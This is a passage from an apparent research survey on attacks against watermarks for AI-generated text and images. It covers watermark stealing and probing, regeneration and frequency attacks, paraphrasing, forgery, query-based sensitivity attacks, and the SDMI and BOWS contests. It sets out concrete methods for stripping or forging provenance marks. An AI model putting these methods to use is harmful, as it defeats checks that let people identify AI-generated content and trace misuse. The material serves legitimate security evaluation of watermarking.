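The unmarked text came from a different language model, so it was the kind of imperfect control that causes trouble with images. This mattered less here because a forger can be wrong about many words and still push the total score over the threshold. It would matter more for someone who claims to know which words are on the green list, since they can't be wrong about many of them.

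### Testing whether a model marks its text

The stealing attack assumes a watermark is present. Gloaguen and colleagues tested for one using only prompts and the model's ordinary answers. Their three tests check for side effects of three kinds of watermark.

| Kind of watermark | What gives it away | Average cost of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Word preferences change with the last few words but not with earlier ones | Under $3 |
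| Fixed-sampling: the random choices come from a secret list of limited length | The same prompt produces identical answers too often | Under $0.30 |
| Cache-augmented: the program marks a context only the first time it appears | Preferences differ between first and repeated requests | Under $0.10 |

In the red-green test, a model finishes a sentence with one of four fruits. The test varies the opening of the sentence and, separately, the digits just before the choice. A red-green watermark depends only on the nearby digits, so if a digit makes "mangoes" more likely after one opening, it should do so after every opening. The test then shuffles the results many times to see how often chance would produce equally consistent preferences. With ten openings, nine digits and 100 answers for each combination, it needs at least 9,000 answers.

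In the fixed-sampling test, if the secret list has 256 possible starting points, a prompt can have at most 256 different answers. A thousand requests with that prompt would produce about 251 of them. An unmarked model writing a story of the same length would give nearly 1,000 different answers.

On open models that the researchers had watermarked themselves, each test's median result was significant only for the kind of watermark it was designed to find. None of the tests found significant evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. These three products could still have been watermarked, because a vendor could have used a kind of watermark the tests don't target, and the researchers don't guarantee that their tests catch every variant of the kinds they do target.

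A positive result also rests on the assumption that an unmarked model's choice of fruit doesn't depend strongly on the digits. That assumption was false for Desyatirikov's small open model, which had no watermark. The evidence on Claude Sonnet 5 was stronger because Desyatirikov also had its earlier, unmarked answers. Comparable unmarked output from the same product is missing for Gemini's pictures.

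### From red-green lists to SynthID-Text

Both 2024 papers predate the watermarks that large vendors now use. In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, members of the same group, applied the group's methods to Google's scheme in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. They found no reliable evidence of a watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API, which agreed with Google's statement that it marked only the Gemini app and website. On their own copy of SynthID-Text, the red-green test detected the watermark every time. SynthID-Text's tournament gives words a varying advantage, whereas a green list gives a constant one, but in both schemes the same preceding words always favour the same candidates.

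The test needs a good estimate of how many preceding tokens the watermark depends on. SynthID-Text skips contexts it has recently watermarked. If testers overestimate this number, the repetition in their prompts triggers this rule, and the watermark disappears from the answers they are studying.

Learning the rules was much harder than detecting the mark. The 2024 stealing attack, with the same 30,000 responses, produced successful forgeries only 4% of the time. The researchers added SynthID-Text's features one by one to a red-green scheme on which the attack had succeeded 82% of the time:

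- Making the mark depend on more preceding tokens cut success to 15%, because the attacker sees each context less often.
- Adding the tournament cut it to 9%. The researchers suspect that this is because their attack treats all favoured words as equally favoured.
- Skipping repeated contexts cut it to 4%, because part of the collected text then carries no mark.

Tripling the number of responses to 90,000 raised success back to 15%. Success fell to 5% with Google's Bayesian detector, which also learns patterns in the marked model's output, because the forgeries came from a different model.

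The group left open whether distillation would work better. In distillation, an attacker trains a model to imitate another model's output, and the copy can pick up the watermark's statistical preferences. *DITTO* (2025) reports that forgery through distillation was highly effective against SynthID-Text. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) had little success at forgery with methods based on word counts. The two results are compatible if distillation captures preferences that word counts miss, but they come from different set-ups, and nobody has yet compared the methods on the same watermarked model.

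Other successors have moved away from fixed counting rules. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps several estimates of the marking rules and chooses among them as the attacking model writes. *RLSpoofer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for moving closer to a goal. The method requires neither the detector nor knowledge of how the watermark works. It exploits the overall statistical difference between marked text and human writing, which can exist even when a scheme is designed to preserve the model's probabilities.

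Some newer attacks get better results because they have more access to the model. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for stealing text watermarks. The 2024 attack needs only a collection of texts, but DE-MARK needs live queries and the model's probabilities for individual tokens, so an outsider who sees only finished chatbot answers could not run it. In *MarkSec*'s tests on red-green watermarks, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of DE-MARK's forgeries, but only 47% to 64% passed when the text also had to meet a quality standard.

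*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) presents a watermark that depends on meaning instead of exact word sequences. The 2024 stealing attack produced no useful forgeries against it, although the detector recognised 97.0% and 99.5% of genuinely marked texts in the two comparisons. The researchers caution that the attack counts short word sequences and was never adapted to their scheme, so its failure is weak evidence that the scheme would resist an attack designed for it.

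The SynthID-Text experiments all used copies that researchers ran themselves, so the figures may not apply to Claude's version. OpenAI's textGrain is newer than all of these studies. It may be the easiest commercial watermark to study from outputs alone, because API customers can collect marked and unmarked text from the same model on the same day.

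## Removing or forging a watermark without querying the detector

A no-box attacker has marked items but no access to the marking or detecting programs, or to the detector's output. After changing an item, the attacker cannot find out whether the change worked. Researchers mostly test such attacks on published watermarks whose detectors anyone can run, so they can measure the result afterwards. Whether a result extends to a secret watermark depends on why the attack works.

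### Rebuilding the picture with another model

In regeneration, an attacker passes a watermarked picture through a generative model that adds no watermark, and keeps the near-copy it produces. In the simplest version, the model compresses the picture into a latent, a short numerical description, and expands it again. The latent keeps the features people notice but not every faint variation between pixels, so part of the watermark disappears. A more thorough version uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The attacker adds noise to the latent, and the model removes the noise.

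The added noise limits every detector, including secret ones. Suppose the latents of the marked and unmarked versions of a picture are a distance Δ apart, and the attacker adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible test for the mark has a true positive rate of

Φ(Δ/σ − 2.33),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If Δ is four times σ, the test can find 95% of the marks. If the two are equal, it can find only 9%, and no later processing can bring back the lost information.

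Adding noise to an image's latent helps an attacker only when the watermark has shifted that latent slightly. Kassis and Hengartner, in *UnMarker* (2025), distinguish non-semantic watermarks, which leave a picture looking the same, from semantic ones such as Tree-Ring, which can affect its structure or content. Noise strong enough to hide a semantic watermark may also change a face in the picture.

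Experiments show the same divide. When Bulychev and colleagues regenerated pictures with a diffusion model, the real detectors still found 4% of Stable Signature marks and 8% of Pixel Seal marks, but 96% of Tree-Ring marks and 98% of StegaStamp marks. They had limited the strength of the regeneration so that it damaged the pictures about as much as their own attack did, and a stronger version might have removed more marks.

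Attackers no longer need special software to remove a watermark. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose image editors a plain instruction to clean up the picture. They tested watermarks and other protective alterations, such as those artists use against style imitation, and found that more capable editors removed more. In four comparisons, the editors also did better than attacks designed for each protection. But the researchers tried eight wordings of the instruction and reported the best result for each experiment. A real no-box attacker couldn't tell which wording had worked best, so the published figures somewhat overstate how well such an attacker would do.

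A watermark that survives regeneration can still be destroyed by other edits. Pleimling and colleagues considered VINE's approach promising because it puts the mark in an image's coarser features, which regeneration tends to preserve, but they found that a very slight crop destroyed the mark.

### Disturbing the picture's frequencies

UnMarker rests on an argument about where a robust watermark can be. A detector has limited computing power, so Kassis and Hengartner reason that it must check the same finite set of features in every picture. The watermark has to move those features into a narrow range that unmarked pictures rarely reach. It must also work on any scene, look natural and survive ordinary editing. Kassis and Hengartner use these requirements to rule out three possibilities:

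- Pixel values vary too much between scenes. Forcing them into one range would cause visible damage, and a mark confined to scattered pixels or the background would not survive noise or cropping.
- Frequencies within one part of a picture depend just as heavily on what that part shows.
- Phases, the positions of the waves that make up a picture, determine its shapes, so they also change from scene to scene.

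That leaves the amplitudes, the overall strengths of the waves. They decline similarly from coarse waves to fine ones across realistic pictures, so a watermark can change them in similar ways in any scene. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that non-semantic marks are mainly in the fine waves and semantic marks mainly in the coarse ones.

The attack looks for an altered picture *x′* that differs as much as possible from the marked picture *x* in its frequencies but hardly at all to the eye:

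maximise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₁, subject to d(x′, x) ≤ t,

where *F* is the Fourier transform, *d* measures visible difference and *t* is the most the attacker will accept. Adjusting pixels separately barely affects coarse waves. Against semantic marks, UnMarker therefore also adjusts a set of filters that change texture over larger areas, mostly where viewers are unlikely to notice.

The argument by elimination has a gap, because a detector can add up tiny effects over many pixels. Suppose a secret random pattern raises half the pixels of a 512 by 512 picture by one brightness level and lowers the other half by one. If brightness varies by about 50 levels across the scene, the pattern can't be detected from any single pixel. But a detector that multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern (+1 or −1) and averages the results gets 1 from the watermark and an error of about 50 ÷ 512, or 0.1,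 from the scene. The watermark therefore stands out by about ten standard deviations, even though pixel values differ completely between scenes. This test depends on the phases of the picture's component waves as well as their amplitudes. Cropping would misalign the pattern, but a detector could search for the right alignment.

UnMarker's success is also only weak evidence that watermarks are in the amplitudes, because the quantity it maximises rises when phases change too. Turning a wave's crests into troughs leaves its amplitude the same but changes its term in *F* by twice that amplitude, so the attack may work for a broader reason than the one its designers give.

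In Kassis and Hengartner's tests, UnMarker defeated all seven watermarks they tried. The best detection rate for a semantic mark fell to 43%. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes combining semantic and non-semantic marks in one image as a countermeasure.

### Changing the latent directly

Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and similar schemes put a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, found a strong statistical dependence between the finished picture's latent and that noise, and designed an attack to break it. MarkNull runs a public diffusion model backwards to estimate the starting noise. It then adjusts the latent to minimise

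(θ − 90°)² + a penalty for visible changes,

where θ is the angle between the latent and the estimated noise, both treated as long vectors. At 90° they are uncorrelated.

For watermarks that do not use the starting noise, the researchers rely on a mechanism closer to regeneration. The public model's decoder cannot produce every pattern of pixels, and they argue that it cannot reproduce most of a faint watermark.

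Cao and colleagues present a mathematical guarantee for the attack, but it needs strong assumptions. Two vectors can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, rotating a vector by 90° gives a second vector that is uncorrelated with the first but completely determined by it. A Tree-Ring detector also works backwards from the altered picture to a new estimate of the noise and looks for the ring there, rather than comparing the latent with the noise. In the experiments, the detector still found 43% of the marks after the attack.

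The guarantee also depends on the public model resembling the one that made the picture. In their tests of starting-noise watermarks, Cao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to attack pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a close relative. Their results are weaker evidence about company models with a different design. They also tried MarkNull on 20 SynthID pictures and used Google's Gemini chatbot to judge the results.

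*DeMark* (2026) describes another attack on latents, aimed at watermarks that use a trained encoder and decoder. The attack rebuilds the image from a sparse representation, in which most values are zero, to suppress the parts that carry the watermark.

### Results change from one watermark to the next

Cao and colleagues ran the main no-box attacks on the same published watermarks, using 100 pictures for each. For the eight watermarks that carry a payload, they measured bit accuracy, the share of payload bits the decoder reads correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

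| Watermark | Regeneration by compression | Regeneration by diffusion | UnMarker | MarkNull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 61% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| Stable Signature | 63% | 49% | 93% | 49% |
| VINE | 97% | 92% | 99% | 65% |
| SleeperMark | 96% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99% | 100% | 99% | 42% |
| Average of all eight | 80% | 79% | 92% | 53% |

The four attacks seemed equally good against HiDDeN, but three of them hardly worked against SleeperMark, so testing only one watermark can mislead. UnMarker, whose designers call it universal, left an average bit accuracy of 92%. It left 93% even for Stable Signature, which Kassis and Hengartner use to illustrate their theory of non-semantic marks. Cao and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, so a weaker configuration does not obviously explain these results, although differences in the images or software could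 matter. The two teams' results roughly agree on Tree-Ring, which has no payload. In Cao and colleagues' tests, its detector found 46% of the marks after UnMarker.

The attacks also differ in speed. On the same graphics processor, UnMarker took more than 700 seconds per picture, while a faster version of MarkNull took half a second. Processing 10,000 pictures would take at least 81 days with UnMarker and under an hour and a half with the fast MarkNull. The fast version removed watermarks less thoroughly, leaving an average bit accuracy of 57%.

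As with SynthID-Image, a mark can remain detectable after its payload becomes unreadable. Bulychev and colleagues reduced the bit accuracy of the RoSteALS watermark to 75%, too low for its error correction to recover the message, yet the detector still found 99% of the marks. Detection requires only more matching bits than chance would explain. With a 100-bit payload, 65 or more bits would match by chance in about two of 1,000 unmarked pictures, so VINE's 65% bit accuracy after MarkNull could still be enough for detection.

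### When low bit accuracy means an inverted mark

Bit accuracy can also fall too low for the watermark to count as removed. If an attack erases a 100-bit message completely, the decoder's output is unrelated to the message, and about 50 bits match by chance. If only 17 match, reversing every bit gives a message with 83 correct bits. Chance alone would produce 17 or fewer matches less than once in 100 billion tries, so the attack has inverted the watermark and left its information in place.

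In Cao and colleagues' experiments on VideoMark, a watermark for video, MarkNull reduced bit accuracy to 50%, the best an attacker can achieve. Two rival attacks reduced it to 17% and 24%, which are worse results for an attacker even though the figures are lower.

A detector that reports a watermark only when many bits match would miss an inverted mark, so the attack would count as a removal until the vendor also checked for unusually few matches. This second check would add false positives unless the vendor made the threshold slightly stricter.

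Accuracy below 50% can also come from a biased decoder. Some decoders favour certain bits even when a picture has no watermark. If all the test pictures carry the same message and the favoured bits disagree with it, accuracy will be below 50% even when the watermark is completely gone. Testing unmarked pictures reveals this bias. Bulychev and colleagues did this and found accuracies of 50% to 53% for their six payload-carrying watermarks. Using a different random message for each picture prevents the problem.

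Inversion makes MarkNull's headline average of 53% harder to interpret, because results below 50% cancel some of those above. The eight results range from 42% to 65% and are on average 7.3 points away from 50%, more than twice the headline average's own distance of 3.1 points. There are no unmarked pictures for comparison, so the 42% for Gaussian Shading could be a slight inversion or a bias in the decoder.

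### Laying a second watermark over the first

Marking and removal programs both search for a small change to a picture, the first to raise a detector's score and the second to lower it. Bulychev and colleagues therefore tested whether marking programs could also remove watermarks. They added each of six watermarks to pictures already marked with each of eight, using two sets of pictures, for a total of 96 combinations.

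Applying the same scheme again usually damaged the first watermark most. A second StegaStamp, Pixel Seal or Video Seal mark almost completely overwrote the first, and did less than half as much visible damage to the picture as the strongest regeneration attacks. For Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, which can only mark a picture as it is generated, the most effective second mark was ZoDiac. It rebuilds a picture with a diffusion model to mark it, so some of its success may come from ordinary regeneration. RoSteALS kept its high detection rate despite the damage to its payload.

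Different watermarks often leave each other intact. In *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) combined eight schemes in pairs and counted a message as surviving only if every bit was correct. Most first messages survived a second mark from a different scheme with little loss, although RoSteALS and a few others did serious damage. No first message survived a second application of its own scheme. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), a second mark reduced one model's bit accuracy by less than a point and another's by 7 to 8 points.

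Petrov and colleagues expected the second mark to overwrite the first, and they leave open why it often doesn't. Coexistence is useful because a distributor may want to add its own mark to a picture that already carries one. Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026), in *Signpost Watermarking*, found that watermarks also coexist in video, and they trained watermarks specifically to tolerate each other.

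The strongest version of this attack on SynthID requires its encoder, which outsiders don't have. A partner company that has the encoder could replace the payload by marking a Google picture again, but Google's detector would probably still report SynthID. An outsider would have to add a different watermark, and the evidence on whether different watermarks can coexist in one picture makes success harder to predict.

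### Paraphrasing text

Paraphrasing weakens a text watermark by breaking up the word sequences that the detector scores. Suppose each token's score depends on that token and the four before it. If someone replaces a random fifth of the tokens, the chance that all five tokens behind a score remain unchanged is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so two-thirds of the signal disappears. Statistical evidence grows with the square root of the text's length, so the detector would need a text about nine times as long to reach the same confidence level.

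Real paraphrases change some parts of a text more than others. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) notes that paraphrasing has had mixed success because it often leaves whole phrases intact or makes the text worse.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated rewriting against three watermarks: a red-green scheme; SIR, which chooses its favoured words according to the meaning of the preceding text; and Adaptive, which marks only the places where the model is unsure what to write. An automated judge rejected any edit it rated as lowering the quality. An attack succeeded if the final watermark score fell within the range of almost all unmarked texts. Volunteers then compared samples of the successful rewrites with the originals. Each pair of figures below gives the success rate, followed by the estimated rate after the volunteers'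 review.

| What each edit changes | Red-green | SIR | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 20%, then 4% | 58%, then 3% | 0%, then 0% |
| One sentence | 57%, then 20% | 75%, then 49% | 19%, then 8% |
| The whole text | 44%, then 18% | 46%, then 14% | 45%, then 18% |

Across all seven editing methods in the study, average success fell from 26% to 10% after volunteers reviewed the rewrites for quality. The 10% figure probably understates how often the attacks work, because a rewrite passed only if a volunteer judged it at least as good as the original. A volunteer who never declares a tie will pick the original half the time even when the two texts are equally good. The samples were also small. For sentence edits to the red-green text, volunteers approved 7 of 20 rewrites, so the true success rate after review could plausibly be from 9% to 33%.

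### The argument that any strong watermark can be removed

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously lowering the quality. *Watermarks in the Sand* offers a proof that no such watermark exists, given certain premises. The attacker in the proof doesn't have to preserve the meaning of a marked essay, and any other essay that would earn the same grade will do. The argument has four premises:

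- The attacker can check whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
- The attacker has a way of making small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often.
- A chain of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one, and after a manageable number of steps the result no longer depends on the starting point.
- The detector rarely flags an answer that has no connection with its secret key.

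The attacker keeps making changes and rejects those that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is in effect a random good answer that the key did not influence, so the detector flags it no more often than any unmarked answer. If one change in ten preserves quality, the attack needs about ten times as many tries as it would if every change did. With a false positive rate of 10%, the basic theorem guarantees success about 45% of the time. It assumes that sequences of quality-preserving changes link the answers in the better half of the model's output. If they link nearly all its answers, the guarantee approaches 90%.

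Zhang and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that checking work is easier than producing it. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this with 795 edits that people had rated. The best automated judge scored 77% on a combined measure of its errors, and mistakes can accumulate over hundreds of edits. But the judges were mostly models from 2024, and Harel-Canada and colleagues expected better ones to weaken this objection.

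Small changes that preserve quality are easy to find in most text and pictures. When a question has only one acceptable answer, no such changes exist, but that answer can't carry a watermark either.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits, with a good story at every stage. Some intermediate versions would probably be incoherent, so a strict quality check could leave the attacker stuck near the original. The researchers also found that after hundreds of edits, language models still correctly identified which of two originals a text came from in all 4,555 tests.

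That result weakens the proof more than it weakens the attack, because an attacker only has to remove the watermark, and a text can lose its watermark while remaining recognisable. In the same study, sentence-by-sentence rewriting took 75% of SIR texts below the detection threshold, although every text remained traceable. A vendor that stored its model's outputs might still recognise such texts by comparing them with the stored copies.

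The fourth premise is the least controversial, since vendors design their detectors to have few false positives.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token passages. For the red-green scheme, the average detection score fell from 6.24 to 1.63, just below the threshold of 1.645 that 5% of unmarked texts would pass. With the average so close to the threshold, a substantial share of the rewrites probably still exceeded it. GPT-4 rated the rewrites only slightly worse than the originals. The researchers had similar success with two image watermarks, Stable Signature and an older scheme, by repeatedly repainting small squares of each picture.

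None of this shows that a particular attack will remove a particular company's watermark. The proof doesn't specify how many steps an attack on SynthID or Claude's watermark would take, and the number could be impractically large. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests, one method of rewriting a whole text took 213 seconds per edit, so 100 edits would take about six hours. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Google's aim of making attacks infeasible at scale.

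The proof's idea of quality also suits some attackers better than others. A student may be happy with a different essay of the same quality. But someone spreading a fake picture of a politician accepting a bribe needs the politician, the money and the setting to stay recognisable, so many pictures of equal quality would be useless.

Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks are still useful, for example to keep AI-generated text out of training data or to make cheating less convenient. They expect better models to help attackers more than vendors, because such models will be better at judging and editing.

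### Forging a mark on other content

People forged watermarks without using the detector before generative AI existed. In *The Watermark Copy Attack* (2000), Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel transferred a watermark from one picture to another without knowing its key. They estimated the mark by subtracting a denoised copy of the marked picture from the marked picture itself, then adjusted the estimate to suit the target picture and added it. The attack works if the detector looks for a pattern without checking that it belongs to the picture. The most vulnerable watermarks are therefore those that use the same pattern whatever the picture shows, which Yang and colleagues call content-agnostic.

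Watermarks in a diffusion model's starting noise have a similar weakness. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) describes two ways to forge them without the key. Both use an unrelated public model to estimate the noise behind a single marked picture. The first attack alters a real photograph until its estimated noise resembles that of the marked picture. The second generates a new picture from the copied noise. SynthID-Image doesn't put its mark in the starting noise, so these results are not direct evidence that outsiders can forge it.

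Re-watermarking can also look like forgery. In Bulychev and colleagues' experiments, when the second watermark used a different scheme from the first, its message was almost perfectly readable, so whoever marked a picture last could claim to own it. But these attackers had the encoders, and outsiders don't have a company's encoder.

The natural defence against copying a watermark from one picture to another is to make the mark depend on the content. Google trains SynthID-Image to discourage such transfer, but training alone cannot guarantee that transfer will fail. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a stricter design. A program computes a short summary of the picture, signs it with a private key, and hides the summary and signature in the picture as a payload. A checker reads the payload, verifies the signature and compares the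 stored summary with a new one. If someone copies the payload to another picture, the signature is still valid but the summaries don't match.

This design needs a summary that stays the same when someone compresses the picture or adds the mark, and that a forger can't reproduce with a different scene. It also needs a large payload, because a signature in the widely used Ed25519 format alone takes 512 bits, while SynthID-O carries 136 bits in total. A vendor could instead keep the summaries in its own database, as Gowal and colleagues suggest with their stored fingerprints, but then outsiders could not check a picture without the vendor's help.

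## What a detector's answers reveal to someone who can query it

An attacker with query access can submit an edited item, read the detector's answer and adjust the next edit, whereas a no-box attacker has to guess whether an edit worked. Each answer shows which side of the decision boundary an item is on, meaning whether it scores above or below the threshold. A single answer reveals very little, but many well-chosen queries can trace the boundary near a particular picture and show which small change would move it across.

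### The boundary in two dimensions

Suppose a picture had only two pixels, with brightness *x* and *y*, and the detector reported a watermark whenever x + 2y was above 10. An attacker who doesn't know this rule has a marked picture with x = 6 and y = 4, so x + 2y is 14. The detector's answer changes at x = 2 if the attacker lowers only *x*, and at y = 2 if the attacker lowers only *y*. If the boundary between the two answers is a straight line, these two points determine it. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at right angles, at x = 5.2 and y = 2.4. This path changes the picture by about 1.8 units, compared with 4 for lowering only *x* and 2 for lowering only *y*.

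The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the detector returns. If it returns only yes or no, each query can halve the range in which a crossing must lie, so ten queries locate one crossing to about one part in 1,000, and 20 locate both crossings. If the detector returned the total itself, three queries would be enough to find the right direction: one for the original picture, one with *x* raised by a unit and one with *y* raised by a unit.

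A detector that can answer "uncertain" has two boundaries, one on each side of the uncertain band. Locating a crossing to one part in 1,000 takes at least seven queries, compared with ten for a yes-or-no detector, and usually takes more than seven because few items fall in a narrow band. Attackers can also tell from an "uncertain" answer that they are getting close, although they still have to reach the far side of the band to remove the mark.

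A greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 brightness values instead of two. Measuring each one's effect would take about 262,000 queries if the detector returns scores, and 2.6 million if it answers only yes or no. At ten queries a day, the yes/no measurements would take about 700 years.

### From the sensitivity attack to modern attacks

Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described this danger in the 1990s, when companies were planning to build watermark detectors into consumer devices. In their sensitivity attack, the attacker first degrades a marked picture until the detector barely detects the mark. A tiny change can then flip the detector's answer, so one query per pixel shows whether brightening that pixel strengthens or weakens the mark. Together, the answers give a rough copy of the secret pattern, which the attacker can subtract from the picture. *VOW* (2026), a paper on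 private watermark checking, traces the research that followed, including a method by Kalker and colleagues for estimating a secret pattern from a detector's behaviour.

Modern attacks need far fewer queries because they look for one nearby point on the detector's boundary instead of mapping all of it. The attacker starts with a copy so badly damaged that the detector no longer reports the mark, then moves it back towards the marked picture, stopping just before detection returns. The attacker queries slightly altered copies to find which way the boundary slopes there, follows the slope to a boundary point closer to the marked picture, and repeats the process.

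*Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (2023) tested such an attack on small pictures marked with HiDDeN. The attack always succeeds because it keeps only versions that the detector reports as unmarked, so the useful measure is how much the picture changes. After 30 queries per picture, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 8 of 255 brightness levels. Random noise had to change pixels by 28 levels to evade detection almost as reliably, and ordinary compression by 54. Having the detector also check for inverted marks did not help, because the attack uses only the detector's final answer.

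*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares two modern neural-network watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, a 2008 scheme with a secret key. Attackers had 2,000 yes/no queries for each of 200 photographs. The modern marks were much easier to remove. Removing every Broken Arrows mark required pixel changes more than five times as large.

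This surprised the researchers, because the attack was designed for nearly straight boundaries like that of Broken Arrows. They suspect that the irregular boundaries of neural networks often pass close to a marked picture, which gives the attacker a better starting point. However, rebuilding pictures by compression damaged the older Broken Arrows watermark more than the modern ones. Neither study tested SynthID. It also uses trained neural networks, so the results are a reason to test it against such attacks, but they can't show how many queries an attack would need.

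If the detector returns scores, an attacker can try random changes and keep those that lower the score, as *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) explains.

### Text detectors leak less through yes/no answers

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* measured how much each kind of answer helps attackers against text watermarks. The table gives their success rates against a version of Aaronson's scheme whose detector flags one in 1,000 unmarked texts.

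| What the attacker sees | Removal by rewriting the text | Removal by changing up to a tenth of the tokens | Forgery by changing up to a tenth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72% | 56% |

Attackers used the yes/no answer mainly to decide when to stop rewriting. They tried increasingly heavy rewrites and kept the first one that passed, so their texts changed slightly less than those of attackers without a detector. With token scores, they could see exactly which words to replace. A single overall score reveals almost as much as token scores, because an attacker can change one token and see how much the total changes. The same may be true of a precise confidence figure that a vendor shows users.

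Yes/no answers also let someone search for a false positive and present it as a successful forgery of the watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, finding one takes about 1,000 queries with unmarked texts on average.

### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry consortium, invited the public to break six technologies for protecting music, four of them watermarks. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, describes the challenge from the attackers' side. For each watermark, SDMI supplied an unmarked song, a marked copy of it and a second marked song. Entrants had about three weeks to produce a version of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could submit attempts to an online judge, called an oracle, but had no access to the marking or detecting programs.

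Craver and colleagues at Princeton, Rice and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto learned more from the matched pair of songs than from the oracle. For one watermark, they measured how marking had changed the first song and reversed the same change in the second. They worked out that this watermark consisted of faint, shifting echoes, then found what appeared to be the same scheme in a patent. Emails from the oracle confirmed that their attacks on all four watermarks had succeeded.

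Craver and colleagues understood the oracle to accept a file only if the mark was gone and the sound was still good. A rejection could mean either that the mark remained or that the sound was poor, which limits what attackers learn but also makes failures hard to interpret. The Register's *How the hack SDMI challenge was run* (2000) describes the judging differently, with sources saying that an automatic detector screened the entries and people known as "golden ears" later judged the sound of those that passed. Failure messages also seemed to include a number, probably the percentage of the mark removed. If both details are right, entrants received something close to a score, and an early success message confirmed only that the mark was gone.

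The two sides then disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000) reports that SDMI evaluated 447 submissions and found no successful attack on three of the six technologies. SDMI counted two others as broken, although its judges could not repeat one attack on other music. The vendor had withdrawn the sixth. Craver and colleagues maintained that they had defeated all four watermarks. They had turned down the prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement, and understood that SDMI therefore no longer considered them entrants.

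Some verdicts were close. Linux Today, quoting Salon magazine, reports that an attack on Verance's watermark failed the listening test by two votes to one. An attack on another company's watermark did not meet the requirement to work on three different songs.

SDMI had good reason to ask entrants to repeat their attacks, since an attack tuned to one song may fail on another. But it gave them only one song to attack for each watermark and barred them from using the files after the three-week contest, so they had little chance to find out whether their methods met the standard. A fairer contest would have published the listening and repetition rules in advance and supplied several marked songs for practice.

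SDMI's oracle for another technology, one meant to authenticate CDs, didn't work. When Craver and colleagues submitted an example that SDMI had supplied as correct, the oracle returned "invalid". They reported the fault, but SDMI never repaired it, so they could not confirm their analysis. Without that known example, they might have taken the rejections as evidence that their answers were wrong.

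As the team prepared to publish, SDMI's counsel warned in a letter of 9 April 2001 that disclosing the findings would go beyond the agreement entrants had accepted and could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing copy protection (quoted in Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*; EFF (2002) also records the threats). The researchers withdrew their paper from a planned conference and went to court. According to a press release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the recording industry responded by promising not to sue them for presenting the work at another conference that August.

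A federal court dismissed the researchers' case in November 2001. They decided not to appeal, citing assurances from the government, the industry and the court, according to EFF's *Felten v RIAA* case page. They could publish, but they won no judgment that protects later testers. Anyone who tests a vendor's detector today should read its terms of use before collecting results.

### The BOWS contests

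Academic researchers ran the next major contests, called Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS). The first began in December 2005 and gave entrants three marked pictures and online access to a fixed detector. An entry had to remove the mark from every picture and stay above a minimum quality, measured by a formula that compared each attacked picture with its marked original. The qualifying entry with the highest average quality won. These rules avoided much of SDMI's trouble because entrants could calculate the quality themselves instead of depending on a later vote by listeners.

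According to Westfeld, a participant from Dresden, the contest's organisers wanted to learn how weak the watermark was and perhaps discover new attacks, rather than prove it unbreakable. One of his successful methods was a specialised version of the sensitivity attack. By the end of the contest, the best attacked pictures differed from the marked ones by less than the rounding error that comes from storing brightness as whole numbers.

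One team used the detector to learn how the watermark worked. It submitted pictures in which it had destroyed almost everything except wave patterns within small square blocks. The detector still reported the mark in a picture so distorted that its typical pixel was wrong by about 160 of 255 levels, which suggested that the detector relied on those patterns. False positives of this kind can help outsiders work out a watermark's structure, even when the pictures themselves are useless.

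The BOWS-2 contest followed in 2007 and used the Broken Arrows watermark. It had separate rounds for ordinary image processing, attacks that used the detector, and attacks that used a large collection of pictures marked with the same key. This separation let people see how much each kind of access helped attackers. Gesny and Giboulot took their false positive rate of one in a million from this contest.

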